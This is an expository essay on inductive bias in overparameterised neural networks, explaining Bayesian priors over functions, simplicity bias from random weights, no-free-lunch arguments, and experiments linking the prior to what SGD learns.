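# Inductive bias as a prior over solutions in overparameterised models

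## Why training data do not determine the trained model

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning algorithm prefer one solution to another when both fit the training data equally well. Any algorithm that generalises from examples needs some. It matters especially for neural networks, which often have many more parameters than training examples. A vast number of different solutions then fit the examples perfectly, and training returns only some of them. Bayesian statistics can describe this selection by treating the network's design and training procedure as a prior, which is a probability distribution over solutions before any data arrive. The data then rule solutions out.

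### Parameters, training and functions

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. The numbers it multiplies by (weights) and adds (biases, which are unrelated to inductive bias) are its parameters, and a parameter setting assigns a value to each of them. Training starts from an initialisation, a parameter setting whose values are drawn at random, usually from a bell curve of chosen width. The training loss measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the correct ones. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers this loss in many small steps. Each step takes a random batch of examples and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on that batch. Many practitioners add weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights that pulls them towards zero.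 Generalisation error is the share of wrong answers on new inputs from the same source as the training data, and researchers estimate it on a test set that they keep out of training.

Many parameter settings can compute the same function, meaning the same input-output behaviour. For example, swapping two units in the same layer of a network, along with all their connections, changes the parameter setting but leaves every output the same. The word "solution" can mean either a setting or a function that fits the training data, and switching between these meanings causes a good deal of confusion.

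*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) treats a classifier's function as the list of labels it gives to the training and test inputs, so the possible functions can be counted. With C classes and T test inputs, C^T functions fit the training set perfectly and differ only on the test set. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 10,000 test images, so 10^10,000 functions agree with all its training labels. Only one of these functions labels every test image correctly, and the overwhelming majority do about as well as guessing. An overparameterised network, which has more parameters than it needs to fit the training data, can probably express nearly all of them.

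### A worked example with three inputs

The problem arises even for functions that take three bits and return one bit. There are 2^3 = 8 possible inputs and therefore 2^8 = 256 functions. Suppose the training set S labels 000, 001, 010 and 011 as 0, and 100 as 1. Each label halves the number of functions that fit, so these five labels reduce 256 functions to 8, one for each way of labelling the other three inputs.

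| Labels on 101, 110, 111 | Posterior if all functions start equal | Posterior if one starts 16 times as probable |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 ("copy the first input") | 1/8 | 16/23 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1/8 | 1/23 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1/8 | 1/23 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/8 | 1/23 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1/8 | 1/23 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1/8 | 1/23 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1/8 | 1/23 |
| 0, 0, 0 ("return 1 only for 100") | 1/8 | 1/23 |

On every unseen input, four of the eight functions return 1 and four return 0, so a learner with no preference among them can only guess. More data do not improve its guesses on the inputs that remain unseen. Even after seven labels, two functions are left, and they differ on the eighth input. Whatever the learner answers for the three unseen inputs, one of the eight functions agrees with it on all three, three agree on two, three agree on one, and one agrees on none, so its accuracy averaged over the eight functions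 is one half.

Now give the learner a preference. Let "copy the first input" have prior weight 16 and each of the other 255 functions weight 1, for a total of 271. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a function f once the training set is known:

P(f|S) = P(S|f) × P(f) / P(S)

P(f) is the prior probability of f. P(S|f) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed labels if f is the true function. Here it is 1 if f fits all five labels and 0 otherwise. P(S), the marginal likelihood, is the total prior probability of the functions that fit. The left-hand side is the posterior. For the favoured function, the prior is 16/271. The functions that fit are the favoured one and seven others, so P(S) is (16 + 7)/271, and the posterior is 16/23, or about 70%.

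The learner can now generalise. For input 101, it assigns probability 19/23 (about 83%) to the label 1, because the favoured function and three of the seven others return 1 there. This confidence comes from the prior rather than the data. The five labels ruled out 248 functions but didn't change the relative probabilities of those that remain, so the favoured function is still 16 times as probable as each of the others, as it was before training. If the true function is "return 1 only for 100", the same learner gets all three unseen inputs wrong.

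Mingard and colleagues ran the same test with seven binary inputs instead of three. Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) fit a training set of 64 examples. A learner that picked uniformly among these functions did no better than chance. Neural networks trained on the same 64 examples did much better when the target function was simple, and badly when it was very complex.

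### Learning needs a bias

Tom Mitchell's 1980 technical report *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* makes the general argument. If a learner can express every possible way of classifying its inputs and rejects only those that contradict a training example, the remaining classifications split evenly on every unseen case, as in the table. The learner can therefore only repeat the labels it was given. To classify new cases, it needs a basis for choosing between generalisations other than consistency with the examples, which Mitchell called bias. A bias can be a restriction, where the learner cannot express some functions, or a preference, where it can express them all but ranks some above others.

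*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) proved what is now called the no-free-lunch theorem. It measured error only on inputs outside the training set and showed that, for any two learning algorithms, there are "as many" target functions on which the first has lower error as on which the second does. If every target function is equally probable, all algorithms have the same expected error, which is one half when there are two labels. By the same count, choosing the method that does worst on held-out data (anti-cross-validation) beats choosing the one that does best (cross-validation) as often as it loses to it.

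Wolpert denied in the 1996 paper that the theorem means no algorithm is really better than another, though people sometimes read it that way. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, repeats that the uniform distribution over problems is a tool for proofs and that he does not recommend believing in it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, point out that treating all 256 functions as equally probable amounts to assuming that past examples carry no information about new ones. Learning is impossible under that assumption, so all learners do equally badly.

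Researchers still dispute which side has the burden of proof. Wolpert argued in 1996 that anyone who uses an algorithm must show that the real distribution of problems favours it, or admit to having no formal justification. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must first justify assuming a uniform distribution, and that he has not done so. They still accept that every learner that works from data alone fails in some situation where another learner succeeds. This weaker conclusion does not depend on the uniform distribution, and it is enough to establish Mitchell's point.

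Real data look nothing like uniform draws. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, including CIFAR-10, to far fewer bits than random labels would need. This let them reject, with extremely high confidence, the hypothesis that the labels came from a uniform draw. But as Wolpert stresses, showing that the distribution of problems is not uniform does not show which algorithm to use on it. An algorithm does well when its bias matches the problems it is applied to, so one also has to find out what bias neural networks have.

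### The random-label experiment

The standard account of generalisation long relied on restricting the model class. If a class is too small to fit arbitrary labels but one of its models fits the training data, that model will probably also do well on new data. Statistical learning theory makes this precise with measures of capacity, which describe how flexibly a class can fit arbitrary labels. A smaller capacity gives a tighter bound on the gap between training and test error.

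Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that this account does not cover neural networks as people use them. They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with every label replaced by a random one. Their small version of the Inception network has 1,649,402 parameters, about 33 for each of the 50,000 training images. Without weight decay or other regularisers (methods meant to discourage overfitting), it reached 100% training accuracy both times. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, compared with 10% for guessing.

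Zhang and colleagues changed only the labels between the two runs, keeping the architecture, size and optimiser settings the same. These factors alone therefore cannot explain why one run generalised and the other did not. Capacity measures have the same problem. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. For these networks it is close to its maximum, so the resulting generalisation bound is trivial.

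Explicit regularisers did not account for most of the networks' test accuracy. Adding weight decay and random cropping raised the small Inception's test accuracy on true labels only from 85.75% to 89.05%. Regularisers mattered more on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, where removing all of them lowered a larger Inception network's test accuracy by 18 percentage points. It still classified 59.80% of test images correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing, and a network of the same design fitted 95.20% of the training images when their labels were random. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For their CIFAR-10 images, this requires roughly 102,000 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception.

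SGD fitted the random labels in the experiment, so it can reach functions that memorise noise. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that this rules out the idea that SGD can reach only a small, well-behaved part of what the architecture can express. SGD does not return noise-memorising functions when the labels are real, and a hard restriction on which functions it can reach cannot account for that.

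Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the small Inception experiment never required a new theory, because much simpler models behave in the same way. His example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the power of each term. It fits a smooth curve to orderly data, but uses its high powers to fit pure noise exactly. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, meaning that the model can express every function but favours some over others. The comparison shows that this behaviour is not peculiar to neural networks. It does less to explain where their preference comes from, since Wilson chose the polynomial's penalty himself, whereas nobody specified one for the small Inception. Sterkenburg and colleagues also object that calling the preference one for simplicity does not explain why it suits the data.

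In a follow-up, *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random initialisations. With true labels, the networks made largely the same predictions on unseen images. When all 20 were trained on the same random labels, their predictions converged on the training images but diverged on all others, although each network grew more confident during training. Across initialisations, the predicted labels for a test image were spread evenly over the ten classes.

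Attri and Guth suggest that networks use no inductive bias when they memorise. The three-input example allows another reading. If the label of 100 is changed from 1 to 0, "copy the first input" no longer fits. The eight functions that now fit all have equal weight, and they split four to four on every unseen input, although the learner's prior has not changed. Random labels may likewise rule out every function that a network's prior favours, leaving an enormous number that have about equal weight under it. The experiment does not distinguish between these readings.

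The second reading is an instance of a more general thesis that training behaves as if it had a prior over solutions. Architecture and initialisation make some functions far more probable than others before training begins, meaning that random parameters compute them far more often. The training data rule out the functions that do not fit, and SGD returns the remaining ones roughly in proportion to their prior probability, perhaps with some additional bias. If this thesis is right, only a tiny fraction of the functions the network can express have a real chance of being learned, and the number of parameters is a poor guide to how many do.

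## The prior over functions that random weights create

Measuring this prior requires no training. One draws a network's parameters at random, records which function they compute, and repeats. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, study the rule that links the parameters to the function. This parameter-function map, M, takes each parameter setting θ to the function that the network computes with it. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, use it to define the prior probability of a function:

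P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] × P_par(θ) dθ

P_par is the prior over parameters, usually the distribution that supplies the initial weights. The bracketed term is 1 if θ computes f and 0 otherwise, so the integral gives the total probability of the parameter settings that compute f. This total is the volume of f in parameter space, measured by probability under P_par, so a large region that random draws rarely land in has little volume.

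A network with real-valued outputs can compute a continuum of functions, and any single function typically has probability zero. Researchers therefore compare functions only by their labels on a fixed list of inputs, as before, or work with a probability density. The posterior is the distribution that remains after one discards every random draw that gets a training label wrong.

### Why some functions have more volume than others

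The parameter distribution P_par is typically Gaussian or uniform over a cube, but the prior over functions P(f) can still be extremely uneven, mainly because functions differ in how much freedom they leave the parameters. If the weight leading out of a unit is zero, the weights leading into it can take any value without affecting the output. A function that needs only a few units therefore leaves the parameters of the others loosely constrained, and it occupies a much larger volume of parameter space than a function that needs precise values everywhere. Swapping units also gives different parameter settings for the same function, but this explains less of the unevenness because it multiplies the number of settings by the same factor for nearly every function.

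Two weights are enough to show the effect. Let f(x) = abx, where a and b are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Only the slope w = ab matters to the function. A model with a single weight, f(x) = wx, can express exactly the same straight lines, so the two models differ only in their priors. Gaunt (2021), in *The basic distributional theory for the product of zero mean correlated normal random variables*, gives a general formula for the density of such products. In this case it reduces to

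p(w) = K0(|w|) / π

where K0 is a modified Bessel function. Near zero it grows like −log|w|, so the density has no upper limit there.

Integrating the density from −0.1 to 0.1 gives a probability of about 0.22 that the slope lies in this range, against 0.08 for a single normal weight. For the range from −0.01 to 0.01, the probabilities are 0.036 and 0.008. Both slopes have variance 1, but the product makes near-zero and steep slopes more likely and moderate slopes less likely. Its |w| exceeds 3 about 2% of the time, against 0.3% for the single weight.

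The peak at zero follows from the geometry of the (a, b) plane. The slope is 0 everywhere on the two lines a = 0 and b = 0, and it is nearly 0 whenever either weight is small. A slope of 1 occurs only on the curve ab = 1, where each weight determines the other.

### The perceptron

Part of the prior has an exact formula for the perceptron, a simple network that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and returns 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) studied perceptrons with n binary inputs and no threshold term (a constant added to the sum). Let t be the number of the 2^n possible inputs that the perceptron labels 1. They proved that every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 has the same probability, 2^−n, for any continuous distribution of weights in which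 flipping the sign of a weight leaves the probability unchanged.

The proof draws the sizes of the weights first and their signs second. All 2^n sign patterns are equally probable, and each gives a different t. With two inputs and weights of sizes 2 and 1, the patterns work out as follows (the input 00 always has sum 0 and label 0):

| Weights | Sum for 01 | Sum for 10 | Sum for 11 | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
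| 2, 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, −1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| −2, 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| −2, −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 | 0 |

This works for any n. For a given sign pattern, flipping the input bits whose weights are negative only reorders the list of inputs, so t stays the same. After the flip, an input gets the label 1 exactly when the sizes of the weights at its ones add up to more than the total size of the negative weights. So t is the number of subsets of the sizes whose total exceeds that of the negative subset. Each sign pattern makes a different subset negative, and ties have probability zero, so each of the 2^n patterns has a different place when the 2^n subsets are ranked by total.

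A uniform distribution over t gives a very uneven distribution over functions. With seven inputs, each value of t has probability 1/128. Only the function that always returns 0 has t = 0, so that function has probability 1/128. The perceptron can express seven functions with t = 1, which share a total probability of 1/128, and many more functions share the same total at each value of t near the middle of its range. If all 2^128 functions of seven bits were equally probable, the function that always returns 0 would have probability 2^−128.

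Besides favouring lopsided labels, the prior favours some functions over others with the same t. A function that copies a single input bit labels half of all input strings 1, so it has t = 64. In Mingard and colleagues' samples, the seven functions of this kind were the most probable of all those with t = 64.

Adding a high-variance random threshold term shifts probability towards the two constant functions, as does adding layers of ReLU units, which pass on positive sums and replace negative ones with zero. The plain perceptron's preference for functions that give most inputs the same label disappears when inputs are coded as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, because every input then has an opposite that gets the other label. The preference returns as layers are added.

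### Sampling functions of seven bits

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P(f) for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. The network had 2,001 parameters and could express almost all of the 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) functions of seven bits. They drew between 10^7 and 10^10 parameter settings from normal and uniform distributions of several widths, and counted how often each function appeared.

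The frequencies spanned as many orders of magnitude as the sample size allowed, and the choice of distribution made little difference. If all functions had been equally probable, the chance of seeing any of them twice in 10^10 draws would have been less than one in 10^18. The r-th most common function had a probability of roughly 1/(89r), so the most common one came up about once in 90 draws. Extrapolating this curve to the rarest function gives a range of 39 orders of magnitude, of which 10^10 draws can reveal only about the first ten.

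The common functions were simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared the probabilities with a bound from algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by length of description:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. Since no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, the experiment used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which reflects how far a standard compression method can shorten the list of 128 outputs. All the high-probability functions had output lists that compressed well.

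The bound holds because a probable function has a short description. If a short program can describe the parameter-function map, it can in principle compute the probability of every function. A code that gives the shortest names to the most probable functions then needs about log2(1/P(f)) bits to name f. For example, a function with probability 1/1,000 has a name of about ten bits. That name and the short description of the map together specify the function, so it cannot be very complex.

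This argument needs a map that is simple compared with the functions it produces. It also needs many parameter settings to compute the same function, since otherwise P(f) could not vary. It shows that an uneven prior cannot favour complex functions, but it does not prove that the prior is uneven. A simple function can still be improbable, although random draws tend to give functions whose probability is close to the bound. Mingard and colleagues note in their 2019 paper that the proof covers only true Kolmogorov complexity, and only functions that are complex enough. The good fit with Lempel-Ziv complexity is an empirical finding. The bound also gives little information about how architectures differ, since it depends on the network only through a and b.

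### Infinitely wide networks

Counting works only when functions recur in the sample, and they stop recurring once the list of inputs is long. Very wide networks offer a way around this. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended Radford Neal's 1994 result for a single hidden layer to deep networks.

The output of a network is a sum of contributions from the N units in its last hidden layer. With random weights of variance σw²/N, these contributions become independent draws from one distribution as the earlier layers widen. By the central limit theorem, their sum approaches a normal distribution as N grows. The outputs for any finite list of inputs also approach a joint normal distribution. A random function whose outputs are jointly normal for every such list is called a Gaussian process. Lee and colleagues derived this limit by widening the layers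 one after another. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues proved convergence for layers that widen together in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

When the mean is zero, as here, the kernel K(x, x′) determines the whole process. It is the covariance between the outputs for inputs x and x′, so it describes how similarly a random network treats the two. Lee and colleagues compute it layer by layer:

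K⁰(x, x′) = σb² + σw² × (x · x′)/d

Kˡ(x, x′) = σb² + σw² × E[φ(u)φ(v)]

Here σb² is the variance of the biases, d is the number of input components, and φ is the activation function, the nonlinear step in each unit. The pair (u, v) is normal, with covariances given by the previous layer's kernel. The kernel now captures the architecture, since the activation function determines the expectation and the depth determines how many times to apply the second line. The kernel no longer depends on the width or the number of parameters, but it still defines a specific prior that gives some functions more probability than others.

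Deeper random ReLU networks produce more similar outputs for different inputs. For two perpendicular inputs of equal length and a network without biases, the outputs have correlation 0 with no hidden layer, and 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 with one, two and three hidden layers. If the sign of the output is the label, the probability that both inputs get the same label rises from 50% to 60%, 66% and 71%. This is why extra layers shifted probability towards constant functions in the perceptron study.

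Real networks have finite width, so the Gaussian process is only an approximation. Valle Pérez and colleagues checked it on ten images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a network with two hidden layers of 784 units. Over 10^7 draws, the frequencies of the labellings closely matched those of the Gaussian process. Narrow networks can differ greatly from it. For example, the model f(x) = abx is a network one unit wide, and the distribution of its slope has the sharp peak and heavy tails described above. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021) derives exact output distributions for deep networks of finite width and shows that deeper networks have heavier tails.

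### How design choices change the prior

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) investigated which parts of a network make its prior favour simple functions. They gave small networks random weights, evaluated them on a regular grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the resulting functions. Their main measure was the average frequency of the waves that make up a function, with higher frequencies counting as more complex. Measures based on polynomials and on compression gave similar results.

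ReLU networks almost always computed low-frequency functions, at every depth and weight scale. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight scale. Weight scale affects ReLU and tanh networks differently because doubling every weight in a ReLU network without biases multiplies the output by a constant and leaves its shape unchanged, while large weights in a tanh network turn gentle curves into sharp steps.

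Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, brought complexity close to its lowest level for every activation function. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in a layer to mean 0 and variance 1, removed the influence of weight scale. Gating, where units multiply one another's outputs, raised complexity. Width had no effect, as the Gaussian-process limit suggests.

Not all neural networks therefore favour simple functions. Teney and colleagues also built a network that gives waves of all frequencies equal weight. With random weights, it produces functions that look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but they found it practically useless because it favours no frequency over another.

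The random-weight prior also helped to predict which tasks a trained network could learn. In one experiment, networks received several whole numbers from 0 to 15 and had to classify their sum modulo M, for M = 10, 7 and 4. Smaller values of M make the label alternate faster as the sum grows. ReLU networks could fit the training data perfectly for M = 7 and M = 4, but they generalised only for M = 10. Some networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations generalised on all three tasks once the researchers tuned the strength of the bias by changing a constant that multiplies the input to each activation. Faster-alternating labels needed a larger constant. Some activation functions failed at every constant, so the right overall level of complexity is not enough. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) also concludes that the preference for simplicity depends on the activation function,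 and is effective on average but not the best match for every task.

Training can still add preferences that P(f) does not contain. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a nine-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 from initial weights of many scales. With plain SGD, a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, the networks fitted over 99.5% of the training images at every scale, but their test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, the gap between the best and worst scales was only 4.3 percentage points. A well-tuned SGD recipe with weight decay eliminated the gap.

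These networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer, so the initial weight scale should hardly change which functions random weights compute. The large gap under plain SGD then comes mostly from how training moved through parameter space, and it could not have been predicted from P(f) alone.

### Transformers

Most of these results concern small, fully connected networks. Language models use transformers, whose attention layers let each position in a sequence take a weighted average of signals from other positions. The weights in this average come from scores that measure how well two positions match.

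The Gaussian-process argument does not carry over directly to attention layers. Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025) proved in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* that the infinite-width limit of an attention layer is not Gaussian under the usual scaling, which divides the scores by the square root of the width. The scores stay random however wide the layer becomes, and the outputs are Gaussian only for fixed scores.

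Two changes restore a Gaussian limit, but both make the model less like real transformers. The first is to use infinitely many heads (parallel attention calculations), whereas real models typically have between 1 and 128. The second is to divide the scores by the width itself. In Sakai and colleagues' setting, this drives all the scores to zero, so the layer no longer compares positions. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (2026) covers networks with attention layers, but it also divides by the width.

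Sampling still works without a Gaussian limit. Teney and colleagues gave the GPT-2 language model random weights, prompted it with one random token (a word or part of a word), and had it generate 100 more. Across 1,000 draws, the sequences were relatively simple on average. They were simpler with ReLU activations and more complex with tanh or sine activations, as in the small networks.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, identify functions that transformers with random weights almost never compute. They use sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit changes to an input that would change the output. PARITY, which indicates whether the number of ones is even, is maximally sensitive because changing any bit of any input changes the output. FIRST, which copies the first bit, has sensitivity 1 at every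 input. Kövér and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, a transformer with random weights has some inputs of sensitivity zero once the inputs are long enough. PARITY and FIRST have no such inputs, so the weight settings that compute either function at all lengths, with a fixed margin between the two labels, have zero volume.

This happens because changing one bit in a sequence of N positions shifts an average by only about 1/N. Layer normalisation can amplify the shift, but strong amplification requires a signal's components to be almost equal, which happens only in a small volume of parameter space. A function drawn uniformly from all Boolean functions has at least one insensitive input with probability of only about 0.63, so the prevalence of such functions does not fully explain the result.

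FIRST, the function that copies the first input, has a very short description, and the perceptron's prior favours it. A short description therefore does not guarantee a high prior probability. However, the theorem concerns a transformer of fixed size and inputs that grow without limit. At moderate lengths, transformers in Kövér and colleagues' experiments learned FIRST reliably but failed on PARITY.

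Running time is another measure of complexity. Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, analysed infinitely wide transformers, which can express any function. For training that depends only on the kernel, they showed how to approximate the trained network's answers in time that grows roughly as T³ with input length T, or T² under a further assumption. If every algorithm for a task takes longer than that, such a transformer cannot learn the task in a way that extends to all input lengths with little extra data.

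In their experiments, transformers learned sorting and string matching in this way, but not parsing, shortest paths or maximum flow. The limit on running time does not explain the failures on shortest paths and maximum flow, since both tasks fall within it. It also does not rule out PARITY, which takes a single pass over the input.

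## How strong a preference for simple functions has to be

A prior can make every simple function more probable than every complex one and still put nearly all its probability on complex functions, because there are so many more of them. Whether a preference for simplicity helps a network generalise therefore depends on how steeply the prior falls as complexity rises.

### Measuring complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function of seven bits is the length of the shortest program that prints its list of 128 outputs. A program can always include the full list, so the complexity is never much above 128 bits. It is lower when the list has a pattern. For example, the function that copies its last input bit has the outputs 01010101..., which a short loop can print.

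Few functions have such a pattern. There are only 2^K programs of K bits, so at most 2^K functions can have complexity K. As Goldblum and colleagues note, this means that the share of n-bit strings with complexity n − k or less is at most 2^(1−k). For lists of 128 outputs, at most one function in 134 million has a program of 100 bits or fewer.

A short program proves that a string is simple, but one may exist even if nobody has found it. Researchers therefore use compression methods, which detect only some kinds of pattern. The Lempel-Ziv method reads a string from left to right and cuts it into pieces, each the shortest stretch that has not occurred before. It cuts 0101…01 into three pieces: 0, 1, and the rest, which only repeats earlier bits. It cuts an irregular string of the same length into many more. The complexity measure is roughly the number of pieces times the number of bits needed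 to point to a position in the string (7 bits for a string of 128 outputs).

Lempel-Ziv complexity misses patterns that do not involve repetition. A short program can print a million binary digits of pi, but their Lempel-Ziv complexity is about the same as that of a million coin flips. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other complexity measures for the functions of seven bits.

### Why the prior has to fall so fast

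Suppose there are exactly 2^K functions of complexity K. A steep prior gives each of them a weight of 2^−K, and a shallow prior gives each a weight of 2^(−K/2). These weights are relative, so they need not add up to 1.

| Complexity K | Number of functions | Steep prior, each function | Steep prior, total | Shallow prior, each function | Shallow prior, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2^10 | 2^−10 | 1 | 2^−5 | 2^5 |
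| 20 | 2^20 | 2^−20 | 1 | 2^−10 | 2^10 |
| 40 | 2^40 | 2^−40 | 1 | 2^−20 | 2^20 |

Under the shallow prior, a function of complexity 10 is 2^15 (about 33,000) times as probable as one of complexity 40, but the functions of complexity 40 are together about 33,000 times as probable as those of complexity 10 because there are so many more of them. The steep prior exactly cancels this growth in the number of functions, so every level of complexity has the same total probability.

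The difference matters once there are data to fit. Suppose there are 64 training labels and the target function has complexity 30. A function unrelated to the target matches all 64 labels with probability 2^−64. Under the steep prior, the functions that fit by luck have a total weight of about 2^−64 at each level of complexity, or 2^−57 over all 128 levels. The target has a weight of 2^−30, far more than all of them combined. Under the shallow prior, the lucky functions of complexity 128 alone have a weight of 2^128 × 2^−64 × 2^−64 = 1, against 2^−15 for the target. Almost all the weight on functions that fit then belongs to those that match the labels only by luck. This rough estimate leaves out near misses, which agree with the target on most inputs, but it shows how a learner can prefer simple functions and still overfit.

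### Weakening the preference on purpose

Mingard and colleagues (2025) produced both kinds of prior using tanh networks, whose preference for simple functions weakens as the weight scale rises. They chose these networks because earlier experiments with ReLU networks could not separate the effect of this preference from the effects of other network properties. At large weight scales, tanh networks enter a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so similar inputs can get unrelated labels.

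The networks had seven binary inputs and ten layers, with 40 tanh units in each hidden layer. The researchers drew the weights from a normal distribution and raised its scale, σw, from 1 to 8. They estimated P(f) and P(K), the total prior probability of all functions with complexity K, from 10^8 random draws at each scale. P(K) was nearly flat at σw = 1, as under the steep prior in the table, but heavily skewed towards complex functions at σw = 8.

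Even the network with σw = 8 is biased towards simple functions. The average function has a probability of 2^−128, or 3 × 10^−39, and Mingard and colleagues estimate that the network's simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable. Each of these still has a probability of only 3 × 10^−14. At most about two million functions have programs of 20 bits or fewer. Even if all of them were as probable as the simplest ones, random weights would compute one of them only about once in 16 million draws. By comparison, in the ReLU network that Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled, the most common function came up about once in 90 draws, or 4 × 10^36 times as often as the average function.

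Mingard and colleagues then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors, using a variant of SGD and 1,000 random initialisations for each target, and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the network with σw = 8 made far more test errors than the one with σw = 1. It typically returned functions more complex than the target, while the latter most often returned a simpler one. The gap narrowed as the target became more complex.

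In another experiment, with 100 training inputs, the researchers discarded every function above a chosen complexity limit. Learners typically could not fit the data when the limit was below the target's complexity, and they generalised best when the two were equal. As the limit rose further, the error of a learner that picks uniformly among the fitting functions grew in proportion to the limit. Statistical learning theory predicts this, because its bound on the error grows with the logarithm of the number of available functions. A complexity limit of K leaves about 2^K functions, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to K.

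The same increase hardly affected the network with σw = 1, because it rarely returned the complex functions that the higher limit allowed. In 10,000 samples, its solutions all had a Lempel-Ziv complexity of about 70 or less, while those found by the network with σw = 8 were all at about 70 or more. A steep enough prior can therefore restrict complexity as a hard limit would, without requiring the right limit to be known in advance.

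Mingard and colleagues could not make the preference much stronger than at σw = 1, so their experiment shows that weakening it increases errors, but not that a flat P(K) is the best prior. Das and colleagues showed in experiments on CIFAR-10 that the weight scale also affects how training moves through parameter space, so some of the extra errors could come from the optimiser. One way to check is to measure how much of SGD's behaviour the prior predicts.

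### Predicting what SGD finds

*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same paper, makes this prediction with Bayes' rule. Let ε(f) be the share of all inputs that a function f labels wrongly. The probability that f fits m randomly chosen training examples is then (1 − ε(f))^m. Averaged over training sets of size m, the posterior is approximately

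P(f|S) ≈ P(f) × (1 − ε(f))^m / P(S)

A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 examples with probability 0.9^64, or about one in 850. It can still have a higher posterior probability than the target if its prior probability is more than 850 times the target's.

There are too many functions to calculate this for each one, so the researchers grouped them by complexity:

P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε(f))^m

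The average is over the five functions of complexity K with the fewest errors, since these account for most of the total. It depends on the target and the number of examples, m, but not on the network. It peaks near the target's complexity, and the peak sharpens as m grows. P(K) depends on the network but not on the data.

The product of the two closely followed the complexities of the functions that SGD found over 1,000 initialisations and training sets. This was true at both weight scales, for three targets and for several training-set sizes. Averaging over one function or 50 instead of five changed little. A prior measured before training therefore accounts for most of the difference between the two networks, leaving little to attribute to the optimiser at this level of detail. However, the product does not predict which of the many functions of a given complexity SGD will return.

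The researchers saw similar patterns on images. Fully connected tanh networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs generalised worse as σw and depth increased. On MNIST, increasing σw also shifted the prior towards complex functions, as measured by an estimate of how densely the boundaries between classes are packed. Corrupting 25% or 50% of the MNIST labels, which makes the target more complex, reduced the advantage of the networks more strongly biased towards simple functions. The researchers could not calculate the likelihood for problems of this size, so they could show that the results resembled those from the small system but could not predict them.

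### From simplicity to generalisation

A preference for simple functions is not enough to make a network generalise. The preference has to be steep enough, and in the network with σw = 8, a preference of 10^25 to one was not. Training also has to follow the prior, which it did approximately in these experiments. Finally, the target has to be simple by the same measure as the functions the prior favours. In the Boolean experiments, the researchers chose the targets, and the advantage disappeared when they chose complex ones.

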